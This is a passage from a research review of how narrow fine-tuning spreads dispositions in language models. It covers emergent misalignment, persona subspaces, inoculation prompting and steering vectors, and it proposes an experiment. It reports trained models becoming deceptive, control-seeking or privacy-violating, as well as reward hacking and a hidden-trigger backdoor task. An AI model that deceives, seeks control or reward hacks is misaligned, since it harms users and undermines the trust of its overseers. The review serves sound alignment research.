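| Incorrect financial advice | 18% | Under .16 on average |
| Wrong mathematics | 0% | .31 for deception |
| Insecure code | 0% | .18 for discrimination |

A study that relied on the eight questions would have found no side effects from wrong mathematics in these models and rated financial advice as slightly worse than sycophancy. Across all the fine-tuned models, the single rate tracked the overall amount of change reasonably well (a correlation of .84) but was much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than .20 on at least one behavior.

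The behaviors tend to increase together. After subtracting each dataset's average, Domingues and colleagues found that a single component, which raises all eight behaviors, accounted for 77.5 percent of the remaining variation. Deception and help with weapons followed it least closely.

Subtracting a dataset's average leaves the differences between models, so the component may largely reflect that some models change a lot after any harmful training and others hardly change. It may therefore not be strong evidence for one general disposition, and it doesn't establish that every dataset affects the same behaviors. The effects differed between datasets in an earlier study that Domingues and colleagues cite. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things. In that comparison, the untrained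 behavior somewhat resembled the trained one.

### Differences between models

The average shift varied widely across the eight models. It was .57 for Ministral 3 and .31 for Llama 3.3, but only .08 for Gemma 4 and .001 for Qwen3.8. Model size had no clear relationship with the shift. The two newest models changed least, which might reflect better post-training. For Qwen3.8, though, Domingues and colleagues suspect a technical reason, because their version of LoRA changed the part of the network that combines information from different tokens in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Part of Ministral 3's large shift may reflect a loss of ability, because its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions fell by 6.7 points.

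Pretraining probably accounts for some of the differences, since it supplies the categories. In Sobotka and colleagues' work with invented creatures, results were mostly stronger at later pretraining checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through pretraining), which supports this explanation. But those results concern facts, so a bad disposition may not follow the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues looked for traces of pretraining in misaligned models by comparing their behavior with that of the pretrained model, before any training as an assistant. Across 1,414 everyday questions, their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about .3 with the pretrained model's, so questions that the pretrained model tended to answer badly were somewhat more likely to go wrong after narrow fine-tuning. This could mean that fine-tuning partly undoes post-training and lets behaviors from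 pretraining return. If so, some of what looks like spread from the trained behavior would be the loss of restraints added in post-training. That would explain why so many bad behaviors increase at once, whatever the training examples were about.

Even good training data can cause some broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

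### Sports teams and political opinions

Narrow training doesn't always generalize to the category people would expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model to name favorite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. Because many Americans associate the South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics, Terry predicted that the two models' opinions would diverge along the same lines.

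He asked each model nine preregistered questions, such as how much it supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9. Both fine-tuned models changed in similar ways, without a clear lean to either side. Both became more favorable to gun rights and to abortion. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both fine-tuned models occasionally answered 1.

When Terry asked the fine-tuned models to explain their most extreme answers, some replies made no sense. One explanation for a rating on abortion read, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". In another case, the model said it had meant to answer 9. The wider range of opinions may therefore be mostly noise from a damaged model. Or both models may have learned to state opinions, which the original usually declined to do. Hahm and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for acacias by training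 on other animals. Here, the two sets of teams served as controls for each other, and the region made little difference.

Training on old bird names affected other behaviors and training on sports teams did not, although both training sets were small and consisted of harmless answers. This is probably because the bird names are stronger evidence of a category. Almost nobody but a 19th-century writer uses a whole series of 19th-century bird names, whereas many liberals support teams from the South, so even a hundred such answers are weak evidence about politics. An association that people readily recognize may therefore still be too weak to spread a disposition from one behavior to another. The earlier calculation for Marlo also fits this explanation, since the tea was much better evidence of the character than flattery was.

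### Predicting side effects before training

The fitted lines and directions all require results from already fine-tuned models. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects from the training data alone. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activity at the last token of each one, which gave a vector h for every layer. They then steered the original model by adding α × h to its activity during test questions, where α sets the strength. The idea is that h contains traces of whatever the examples have in common, including features a reader wouldn't notice.

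The method was tested on datasets that make a model favor a certain animal, place or politician, although the examples appear unrelated to it. Human and automated screening had removed any example with a visible connection. Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o about the data predicted any of the preferences. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favorite.

| Favorite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
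|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but almost none of the effect. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the preference nearly vanished. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also eliminated the preference for New York, so that change probably had little to do with the hidden bias. In a second model, the method predicted a rate of 23 percent for pandas, but the actual rate was 63 percent.

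Adding h can't reproduce everything that training does. Training can strengthen a weak signal over thousands of small updates, as it apparently did with Reagan, while h reflects only the signal's initial strength. But the method is faster, taking about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning, and as few as four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise.

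The success of these predictions also supports the view that similarity can extend beyond what is visible in the text. A panda dataset that never visibly refers to pandas can still have something in common with pandas in the model's internal activity. Similarity ratings from people, or from another model that reads the examples, would miss this connection.

The reported accuracy is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and used the best result as their prediction. The right value varies with the model and the subject, and a developer who hasn't trained the model yet has no obvious way to choose it.

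## Whether varied or typical training examples spread further

A developer can rarely change how similar two behaviors are, but can choose the training examples. In experiments, people tended to draw broader conclusions from varied cases, and also from typical ones. If fine-tuning works the same way, a developer could increase or reduce how far a disposition spreads without changing the amount of data.

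### Four kinds of variety

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several different properties of a training set. Suppose a developer has 100 examples of Marlo flattering students about their essays and wants to add 900 more. The developer could do this in at least four ways.

| What the developer adds | Example | Rough equivalent in property induction |
|---|---|---|
| More examples | Compliments to other students on other essays | Hearing about more robins that have the property |
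| More wordings | The same compliments in different words | Hearing the same fact about robins from several people |
| More subjects | Compliments on business plans and tax returns | Hearing that robins in other countries have it |
| More behaviors | Recommendations of the tea | Hearing that penguins have it too |

Training examples add premise diversity within Marlo's category only when they show more behaviors, because the category's members are habits. A compliment on a tax return is still flattery, so it doesn't give the model a second habit to generalize from. Varying the subject of the compliments adds premise diversity for a different question, such as whether the model will also flatter people about their cooking.

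The other kinds of variety can still affect what a model learns. Berglund and colleagues found that training on 300 different wordings of an invented chatbot's description worked much better than training on 300 copies of one wording. More data can increase the spread to other subjects, but in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments it did so largely by strengthening the trained behavior.

Some experiments that seem to test variety change only the amount of bad data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers about code, finance, health or law, of which between 10 and 90 percent were correct. This changes how much bad data and contrary evidence the model sees within one subject, but not how many subjects the bad data covers. Adding subjects usually makes the training set larger, so a fair test of variety has to keep its size fixed.

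### Bad advice on one subject or four

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran such a test on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The bad data covered four subjects: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Each full training set contained about 230,000 tokens of responses, either all on one subject or split equally among several. Nadaf counted tokens instead of examples because responses on some subjects were more than twice as long as on others. Nadaf also used the same number of updates for every set.

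The main measure did not involve judging new answers. For each of 52 questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf had a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length, and calculated how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the misaligned one:

rise = log p(answer | question) after fine-tuning − log p(answer | question) before

The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The second column of figures subtracts the rise for the aligned answer. The last column gives the share of newly sampled answers that a judge model classified as misaligned.

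| Training data | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise relative to aligned answers | Judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, four subjects | 128.2 | 44.4 | 26.9% |
| Bad, one subject (average of four models) | 117.7 | – | 15.4% |
| Bad, four subjects learned separately and merged | 115.6 | 53.5 | – |
| Harmless, four subjects | 115.2 | 38.0 | 1.0% |

On the main measure, spreading the bad data over four subjects had more effect than concentrating it on one. The effect was 10.6 nats larger than the average for the four single-subject models, and 7.4 nats larger than for the most affected of them.

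To test whether the effects of the four subjects simply add up, Nadaf trained a separate set of LoRA parameters on each subject, using a quarter of the total data for each, and added the four resulting changes to the original model without further training. If the effects were additive, this merged model should have matched the model trained on all four subjects together. It fell 12.6 nats short (interval 9.3 to 16.0), so training on the subjects together had an effect that adding the separate changes did not reproduce.

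The harmless mixture, which contained secure code, good medical advice and two sets of technical questions and answers, tests whether variety alone raises the score. It raised the score by 115 nats, compared with 128 for the bad mixture. The difference was 13.0 nats (8.5 to 17.5), so the badness of the data mattered. But most of the rise has little to do with misalignment, and may only reflect that the stored answers resemble fine-tuning data in style.

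Nadaf also did not train a model on harmless data about a single subject. Showing that variety makes bad data worse would require a larger gap between bad and harmless data with four subjects than with one. The extra 10.6 nats could therefore come from an effect that variety has with harmless data too.

The result also depends on the measure. Fine-tuning made the aligned answers more likely too, but much less in the merged model than in the model trained on everything together. When Nadaf subtracted this increase, the merged model was 9.2 nats ahead instead of 12.6 behind. The bad mixture's advantage over the harmless one fell to 6.3 nats.

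The judged answers don't establish whether training on more subjects makes a behavior spread further. The difference between 26.9 and 15.4 percent could easily be chance (p = .15), and a model trained on two subjects, code and finance, reached 41.0 percent. If the number of subjects were the main influence, that model's rate should have fallen between the other two. Nadaf also couldn't measure how well each model had learned its training data. The four-subject model may have learned the trained behavior better, which would be enough to make the behavior spread further.

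Nadaf concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increases broad misalignment. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that spreading the data out does not noticeably reduce its effect. Even the evidence for that claim comes from one 14-billion-parameter model, one set of four subjects and, for most of the training sets, one training run.

### Training agents on fewer subjects

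A terminal agent is a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on tasks from eight areas, such as debugging, security and data processing. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent when it solved a task, and then repeated the training with tasks from fewer areas. All versions attempted the same 300 or so new tasks from all eight areas.

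| Areas in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 32.3% |
| Two | 49.2% |
| Four | 53.6% |
| Six | 55.2% |
| Eight | 53.9% |

Cutting the areas from eight to four made practically no difference. Performance fell somewhat with two areas, but each rate was measured on 300 tasks and has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the drop could be noise. Even a real drop could come from having less data, since training on two areas used only about 800 of roughly 3,500 tasks. The result for four areas is more informative, because the agent did just as well with less data and less variety.

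This seems to conflict with Nadaf's conclusion, but solving a task is a skill, and variety may affect skills and dispositions differently. An agent that learns to solve debugging tasks has no reason to try less hard at security tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice, however, might be careless about everything or only about medicine. Adding bad financial advice to the training data makes it less likely that the carelessness is limited to medicine, so a second subject adds information even if the model already has plenty of knowledge about finance.

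A skill may also require knowledge that examples from one subject don't teach. In another comparison, Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned the agent on about 13,600 worked examples from either a narrow or a varied collection. The two versions performed about equally well at first, but after reinforcement learning the one trained on varied examples was substantially better. The narrow collection contained almost no examples of running code or installing software, which the agent needed later. Varied examples therefore worked better than the same number of narrow ones, but flattering people about their tax returns doesn't require comparable knowledge.

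When the total amount of data is fixed, more variety also leaves less data for each subject. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) compares 24 mixtures of five kinds of reasoning task. Ciphers make up 72 percent of one mixture and 20 percent of the balanced one. This loss matters for some skills. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tests 21 mixtures of mathematics, code and instruction-following data, and models usually predicted text from a domain best when that domain dominated the mixture. In Nadaf's experiment, however, a quarter of the bad medical data had nearly as much effect as the full amount (118 nats against 121). If this holds for other dispositions, a developer would lose little of the effect by replacing most of the examples with different ones.

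The agents also acquired some dispositions. Yao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly changed general working habits, such as checking a result before declaring a task finished or giving up on a command that keeps failing. Twelve such habits predicted success much better than particular skills did. Given one successful and one failed attempt, a classifier based on the habits ranked the successful one higher 74 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent, close to chance, for one based on skills. When agents were trained only on debugging and systems tasks, these habits also changed in the other six areas.

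A disposition can spread even when the training examples cover only one subject. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model rewarded for beneficial behavior only in conversations about health. On 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, it did better than a model trained with the same amount of computation, and its average advantage over all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. How much further a disposition spreads when the subjects are varied is still an open question.

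None of these experiments tests premise diversity among behaviors, because they vary only the subject areas in which a model gives bad advice, solves tasks or behaves well.

### Typicality and the center of the training data

The evidence on typicality is weaker still, because none of the fine-tuning experiments described so far tests it directly. Li and colleagues predicted misalignment using distance from the average of the training prompts. That average depends on what the developer trains, so the distance doesn't measure typicality. If the developer trains only the tea habit, with prompts about drinks, a question about coffee will be close to the average, even though the tea habit is the least typical of Marlo's habits.

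The distance also describes the test prompt, whereas in people the typicality of the premise (here, the trained behavior) matters most. Typicality has to be measured from the described category. A habit's average similarity to the character's other habits would work, because it stays the same whichever habit the developer trains.

### An experiment that separates the three factors

The three factors are hard to separate because they all depend on similarity. A typical habit resembles many others, so it probably resembles the one being tested. A varied pair is also more likely to include a habit close to the tested one. One solution is to control each factor at a different stage of the experiment.

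| Factor | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | The character's other habits in the documents | Fine-tuning examples and test questions |
| Diversity | The second of two trained habits | Documents, first trained habit and test questions |
| Similarity | The untrained habit that the experimenter measures | Documents and fine-tuning examples |

An experimenter can change how typical a habit is by changing the documents rather than the habit. Recommending a brand of tea is unusual for Marlo, but it would be typical of an assistant whose other habits were recommending a particular bookshop, airline and phone. The experimenter would write two sets of documents about a character, both describing the five habits used in training and testing along with four extra ones. The extra habits would be equally similar to each other in both sets, but they would resemble the trained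 habits in one set and have little in common with them in the other. Because both versions use the same fine-tuning examples and test questions, a difference in results can't come from one habit being easier to learn or to elicit.

For diversity, the experimenter would train the model on habits A and B, which are similar, or on A and C, which are not. The untrained habits to measure are X, which resembles A, and Y, which resembles none of the trained habits. The similarity ratings should look roughly like this:

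| Trained habit | Similarity to A | Similarity to X | Similarity to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | .6 | .2 |
| B | .7 | .3 | .2 |
| C | .2 | .3 | .2 |

A is the trained habit closest to X in both pairs, and B and C are equally similar to X. So if training on A and C brings out X more often than training on A and B, the reason can't be that C is closer to X.

To find such habits, the experimenter could write several dozen candidates, have people rate how similar the behaviors are (ignoring their topics), and choose sets that fit the pattern. Harmless quirks such as ending a reply with a proverb would be best, because post-training probably neither encourages nor discourages them. The quirks should also be possible in reply to almost any request, so that the examples of every trained habit can use the same user questions. Otherwise, the more varied pair of behaviors might also cover more subjects.

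The documents could follow the procedure of Hahm and colleagues but leave out the claims that people who prefer other animals also prefer other trees. Each document should mention all nine habits, in varying order and at similar length. Otherwise the model might connect two habits more strongly just because they appeared together more often.

The experiment would need three document conditions (the two sets and no documents) and five fine-tuning conditions:

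- no fine-tuning
- habit A alone
- habits A and B
- habits A and C
- close alternatives to A and C, such as a different brand of tea, which the documents never mention

This makes 15 versions of the model for each character. The joint effect, the extra change that fine-tuning causes after document training, can be calculated separately for each document set. The condition with A alone would show whether adding a similar habit reduces the spread, as it sometimes does in people. All the fine-tuning sets should have the same number of response tokens and updates, as in Nadaf's experiment.

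The experimenter should measure every habit separately, including a few that the documents don't mention. An average over X and Y could hide the effect of similarity, just as a single misalignment rate hid differences between the models in Domingues and colleagues' study. The experimenter should also ask the document-trained models about each habit, to check that they learned the descriptions.

Comparisons are fair only between models that show the trained habits equally often. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adjusts for differences by dividing the rate of misalignment in other domains by the rate in the trained one. But this ratio can change even when the relationship between the two rates does not. On the invented line used earlier for unsafe advice, 10 percent in the trained subject corresponds to 10 percent in the new one, and 50 percent corresponds to 31 percent.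 The ratio falls from 1 to about .6 although both models lie on the same line. It would be safer to save each model many times during fine-tuning and compare versions that show the trained habits equally often.

A judge model could label most of the responses, but people should check a sample. Li and colleagues found that their judge's evilness scores correlated with human ratings at only about .6. It should be much easier to agree on whether a reply recommends a particular tea.

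One character would not be enough, and neither would three. The rate of the untrained behavior varied widely across Hahm and colleagues' three characters, so the effect of diversity could also vary a lot. Suppose that it varies between characters with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a guess). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points, the experimenter would need

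n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 20 / 10)² ≈ 31 characters

With 15 versions each, that is about 470 models. The total would be smaller if characters drew on a common pool of habits, because they could then share the models trained without documents. The experimenter could also train a habit in one character and test for the same habit in another.

The formal models predict different results. The similarity-coverage model predicts that typical trained habits and a varied pair will both bring out X and Y more often. Sloman's feature-based model predicts that typicality will have no effect here. A Bayesian model with strong sampling predicts that adding B to A will make Y less likely, while adding C will make Y more likely. If similarity alone determines what spreads, X will appear more often than Y in every version, and neither the extra habits in the documents nor the choice between B and C will make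 a difference.

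## What inside the model carries the spread

Expression rates can show that training on flattery brings out the tea habit, but not why, because different changes inside the model could produce the same rates. Researchers disagree about which changes are responsible. According to the character explanation, training on flattery changes the model's representation of who the Assistant is, and the model then shows the new character's other behaviors too. According to the overlap explanation, the model uses some of the same internal activity for flattery as for other behaviors, so training that strengthens flattery also strengthens the others without involving a character.

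The disagreement resembles the one between category-based and feature-based models of human induction, with characters as the categories and shared activity as the shared features.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues describe the character explanation as a kind of Bayesian inference. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each training example then makes the versions that would have given the response it contains more probable, and the others less so. Training still leaves a distribution, so different versions can appear in different conversations, depending on the wording of the prompt or on chance.

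The character explanation accounts for a result that similarity between behaviors doesn't easily explain. Training on insecure code causes much less misalignment if the users' prompts explicitly ask for such code, even though the responses are essentially the same. On that explanation, writing bad code unasked suggests malice, while writing it on request suggests only that the model follows instructions. Adding such requests to the training prompts is called inoculation prompting.

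The same reasoning applies to the earlier invented example, in which the model gave Marlo a probability of 1 percent before fine-tuning and 10 percent after training on flattery. If every training prompt had asked for flattery, and every possible character would have complied, the examples would have fit all the characters equally well. Marlo's probability would have stayed at 1 percent, and the model should hardly ever show the tea habit.

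A more mundane explanation is that a prompt asking for insecure code already makes insecure code likely, so training has less to change. Nadaf partly checked this by calculating how the first training update would affect misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A prompt that made the bad behavior unsurprising changed the update's direction as well as its size, so the update favored misaligned answers less. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not continue the training to see whether the final model behaved better.

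Some of the evidence for characters comes from inside models. Marks and colleagues cite work by Miles Wang and others on features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept. In misaligned versions of GPT-4o, one feature had become more active. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues also point out a bias in such evidence. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, so researchers may find mostly the reused ones.

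However, training a model on text about a bad character doesn't reliably make the Assistant behave like that character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model could make up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with related content did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial prompt-response pairs based on the same content did.

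The character explanation is consistent with this, since a document about a manipulator is not evidence that the Assistant is one. But Vetter and colleagues think the structure of the responses, or the phrasing typical of model-written text, also matters, and neither has much to do with character.

Another awkward result concerns text that the Assistant doesn't write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a harmless math problem or with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads", which meant the math problem, 88 percent of the time and with "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks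 and colleagues offer several explanations, including a kind of overlap in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes.

They don't claim that characters explain everything a model does, or that the Assistant is one consistent character. They also attribute some strange behavior to the model simulating a character badly. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the explanation hard to refute, a weakness it shares with Bayesian models of human induction.

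### The default persona and other contexts

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that a model has a default persona, which appears when there is no system prompt, and local personas that particular system prompts bring out. In this account, the default persona influences behavior in every context, so training that changes it should have widespread effects, while training that changes only a local persona should have little effect under other prompts.

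The researchers fine-tuned 120 models, covering two original models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, sycophancy, reward hacking and reasoning more briefly. For each model they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt was from the default. They put 10,000 passages of web text after the prompt, averaged the model's activity at the last token, and compared the result with the same average for no system prompt. Training under more distant prompts produced narrower behavior, with an average correlation of .72 for Qwen3-4B and .59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

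Moving a prompt closer to the default also made later training spread further. The researchers trained the model to respond under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it would with no system prompt. When they next trained reward hacking under the mentor prompt, it spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 points to −0.1. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. For sycophancy, it fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but a control with two unrelated personas also reduced it, to 16.9, so some of that drop may come from extra training.

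A developer could use this to contain a behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to reward hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" while penalizing any change in its responses when it had no system prompt. The rate of reward hacking under other prompts was 10.7 percent, compared with 69.5 percent without the penalty. Under the training prompt, the rate was slightly higher with the penalty (74.2 percent) than without it (69.0 percent).

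These experiments are good evidence that the default context matters, but weaker evidence that a persona is the reason. The averages reflect everything about a system prompt, including its topic and wording, and the distance is the same kind of measure Li and colleagues used for similarity between prompts. If the default lies near the middle of the tested prompts, any prompt close to it is also close to the others on average. Similarity between contexts would then predict the same correlation, even if the default were just a typical context. To test this, the researchers could check whether distance from the default predicts narrowness better than average distance from the test prompts does.

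The theory also concerns where a trained behavior appears, not which other behaviors come with it. It predicts that flattery will spread to more contexts if the developer trains it without a system prompt than with one that describes an unusual character, but it makes no prediction about the tea.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

If a persona causes the spread, removing its representation should stop the spread. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first finding a representation of reckless speakers in the original model:

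1. Generate a response under a neutral system prompt.
2. Run the model on that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful.
3. Average the difference in activity over the tokens of the response.
4. Repeat this with other descriptions and keep the four directions that best summarize the differences.

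The four directions define a subspace, a small part of the 5,120-dimensional space of the model's activity. The response is identical both times, so the difference reflects how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf repeated the procedure for four subjects, including code. The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of .51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than .001 for random subspaces. The shared part was mostly distinct from a subspace for writing style.

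Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, this changes the activity h to

h′ = h − UUᵀh

In a separate test, Nadaf added the reckless direction to the activity of the original model, without any fine-tuning.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
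| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, reckless direction added (highest strength with coherent answers) | 45.4% |

Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the addition, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. This is strong evidence that the subspace matters for broad misalignment in this model. Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt, who removed a similar direction from models of two other sizes and found that misalignment fell in both.

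But removing the subspace also eliminated the trained behavior. The score for giving bad advice on the training subject fell from .90 to zero. A model that hasn't learned the behavior has nothing to spread, so this can't establish that the subspace connects one behavior to others. Nadaf adds that both results come from the same alignment ratings, so anything that improves all the answers will lower both. For Marlo, a more convincing result would be a model that still flatters people but has lost the tea habit.

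The random control was also imperfect because, although it had as many directions as the persona subspace, it may have carried much less of the model's activity, so removing it may have been less disruptive. Still, answers became more coherent without the persona subspace, so it isn't vital to the model's general functioning.

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment (interval 17 to 52). Either other parts of the model carry the rest, or removal at that stage is less effective. In another experiment, Nadaf stopped the updates from changing the weights along these directions, without altering the activity. This made almost no difference (26.6 against 26.7 percent), so a developer who finds a disposition in a model's activity still doesn't know which weights to protect.

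Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning changes the model's representation of who is writing, partly because the subspace exists before the harmful training starts. But the overlap explanation also predicts that the subspace would already exist. A model could use one representation of recklessness for both medicine and code without connecting it to a character. Nadaf's procedure contrasts reckless speakers with careful ones, so it can find a trait that appears across many topics. It can't show that unrelated traits belong together, which is what Marlo's tea habit depends on.

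Malicious intent also accounted for little of the change from the first update. An update on insecure code favored misaligned answers more than an update on the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7 percent of what the two had in common. An update on ordinary, harmless chat favored misaligned answers even more than the update on insecure code did.

### Evidence against a single bad character

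Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. If it were, models trained on different kinds of bad data should change in roughly the same way. Soligo and colleagues had reported this in an earlier study. They calculated a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model from differences in its average activity, and these directions were very similar across datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above .8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

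Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in different formats.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | .77 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Risky financial advice and insecure code | .18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | .80 |
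| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | .46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −.12 |

The directions for dangerous medical advice and for tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos were very similar when both datasets were in chat form, even though the subjects have little in common. Rewriting the tastes as code removed the similarity. The format of the examples seems to matter more here than what they reveal about the speaker's character.

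This also qualifies Nadaf's finding that three separately trained models had changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of .90. All three had learned from bad advice in chat form, and Li and colleagues found high similarity in such cases too.

In the OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent. The two models therefore don't depend on one shared direction in the same way. It would still help to know what removing a random direction does, because a low starting rate leaves plenty of room for any disruption to increase it.

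For the other main argument, Li and colleagues made the original model evil by prompting it, using either a system prompt that told it to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. They then checked whether its answers became less evil as questions got further from the insecure-code dataset, as the answers of a model fine-tuned on that dataset do. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness.

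| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −.86 | −.08 | .23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −.64 | −.28 | −.01 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −.65 | −.66 | .77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −.84 | .69 | .72 |
| Average | −.75 | −.08 | .43 |

The average for the evil system prompt is close to zero, but the models differed widely. In OLMo, the trend was as strong as after fine-tuning, and in Gemma it was almost as strong in the opposite direction. Only fine-tuning had a consistent effect. This is not very surprising, because the prompted models had never trained on the insecure code, so there was no particular reason for their answers to depend on distance from it.

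The comparison rules out a simple version of the character explanation, in which fine-tuning makes the model equally evil everywhere. Marks and colleagues don't hold that version, since they expect the persona to vary with context. A model could represent the Assistant as malicious mainly in conversations that resemble the training examples. But then the character explanation must rely on similarity between prompts to predict where the character will appear.

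Neither explanation easily accounts for the large effect of adding random tokens to a question. A random token is not evidence about anyone's character, and distance from the training data did not predict the effect. Some strange strings make a model comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit flaws in how the model simulates the Assistant. The random tokens may work in a similar way.

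### A constant vector

Fine-tuning might spread a behavior much more simply than either explanation suggests. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks in which the model has to work out what its training examples have in common. In one task, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options, though the examples never labeled that option as risky. They then tested whether the model would describe itself as risk-seeking.

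They trained LoRA parameters in a single layer and looked at what these parameters added to the model's activity, both for a training example and for an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along one line. So the training had roughly the effect of adding the same vector v to the activity h, whatever the text was about:

h′ = h + v

Wang and colleagues then trained such a vector directly instead of using LoRA. It worked at least as well on every task except one with a hidden trigger. They suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept, such as risk, and that many of its later computations use this representation. Strengthening it would improve performance on the training examples and also change everything else that depends on it. In a version of the model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with the vector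 included "cautious" and "lowering".

For Marlo, a thousand examples of flattery would add one vector, and the later layers would turn it into behavior. This account fits both explanations, because the vector could represent Marlo, flatterers in general or a wish to please.

It also does not explain the link between flattery and the tea. When Hahm and colleagues added a vector for preferring owls, acacias appeared only in the model trained on the documents. The documents must therefore have changed what the model does with such a vector. Hahm and colleagues leave explaining that change to future work.

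The account has other gaps:

- In the tasks about unnamed cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name, such as "City 12345". The prompts about Marlo have no code name, so something else would have to determine where the vector acts.
- Repeated training on the same function produced quite different vectors. They also bore little resemblance to the difference in activity between the code name and the real concept. A developer therefore can't detect a disposition just by looking for one known vector.
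- On the tasks about cities and functions, the model largely failed the tests of out-of-context reasoning when LoRA covered all the layers, as it usually does in practice.

But a constant vector can have effects that depend on the prompt. In the hidden-trigger task, the model had to make risky choices only when the trigger was present. Wang and colleagues always added the same vector to the last token, and the model still distinguished the two cases almost perfectly on new examples. So the uneven spread that Li and colleagues found doesn't rule out a constant vector. However, the model could not report that it had a trigger with either the vector or LoRA, so this result doesn't explain successful out-of-context reasoning.

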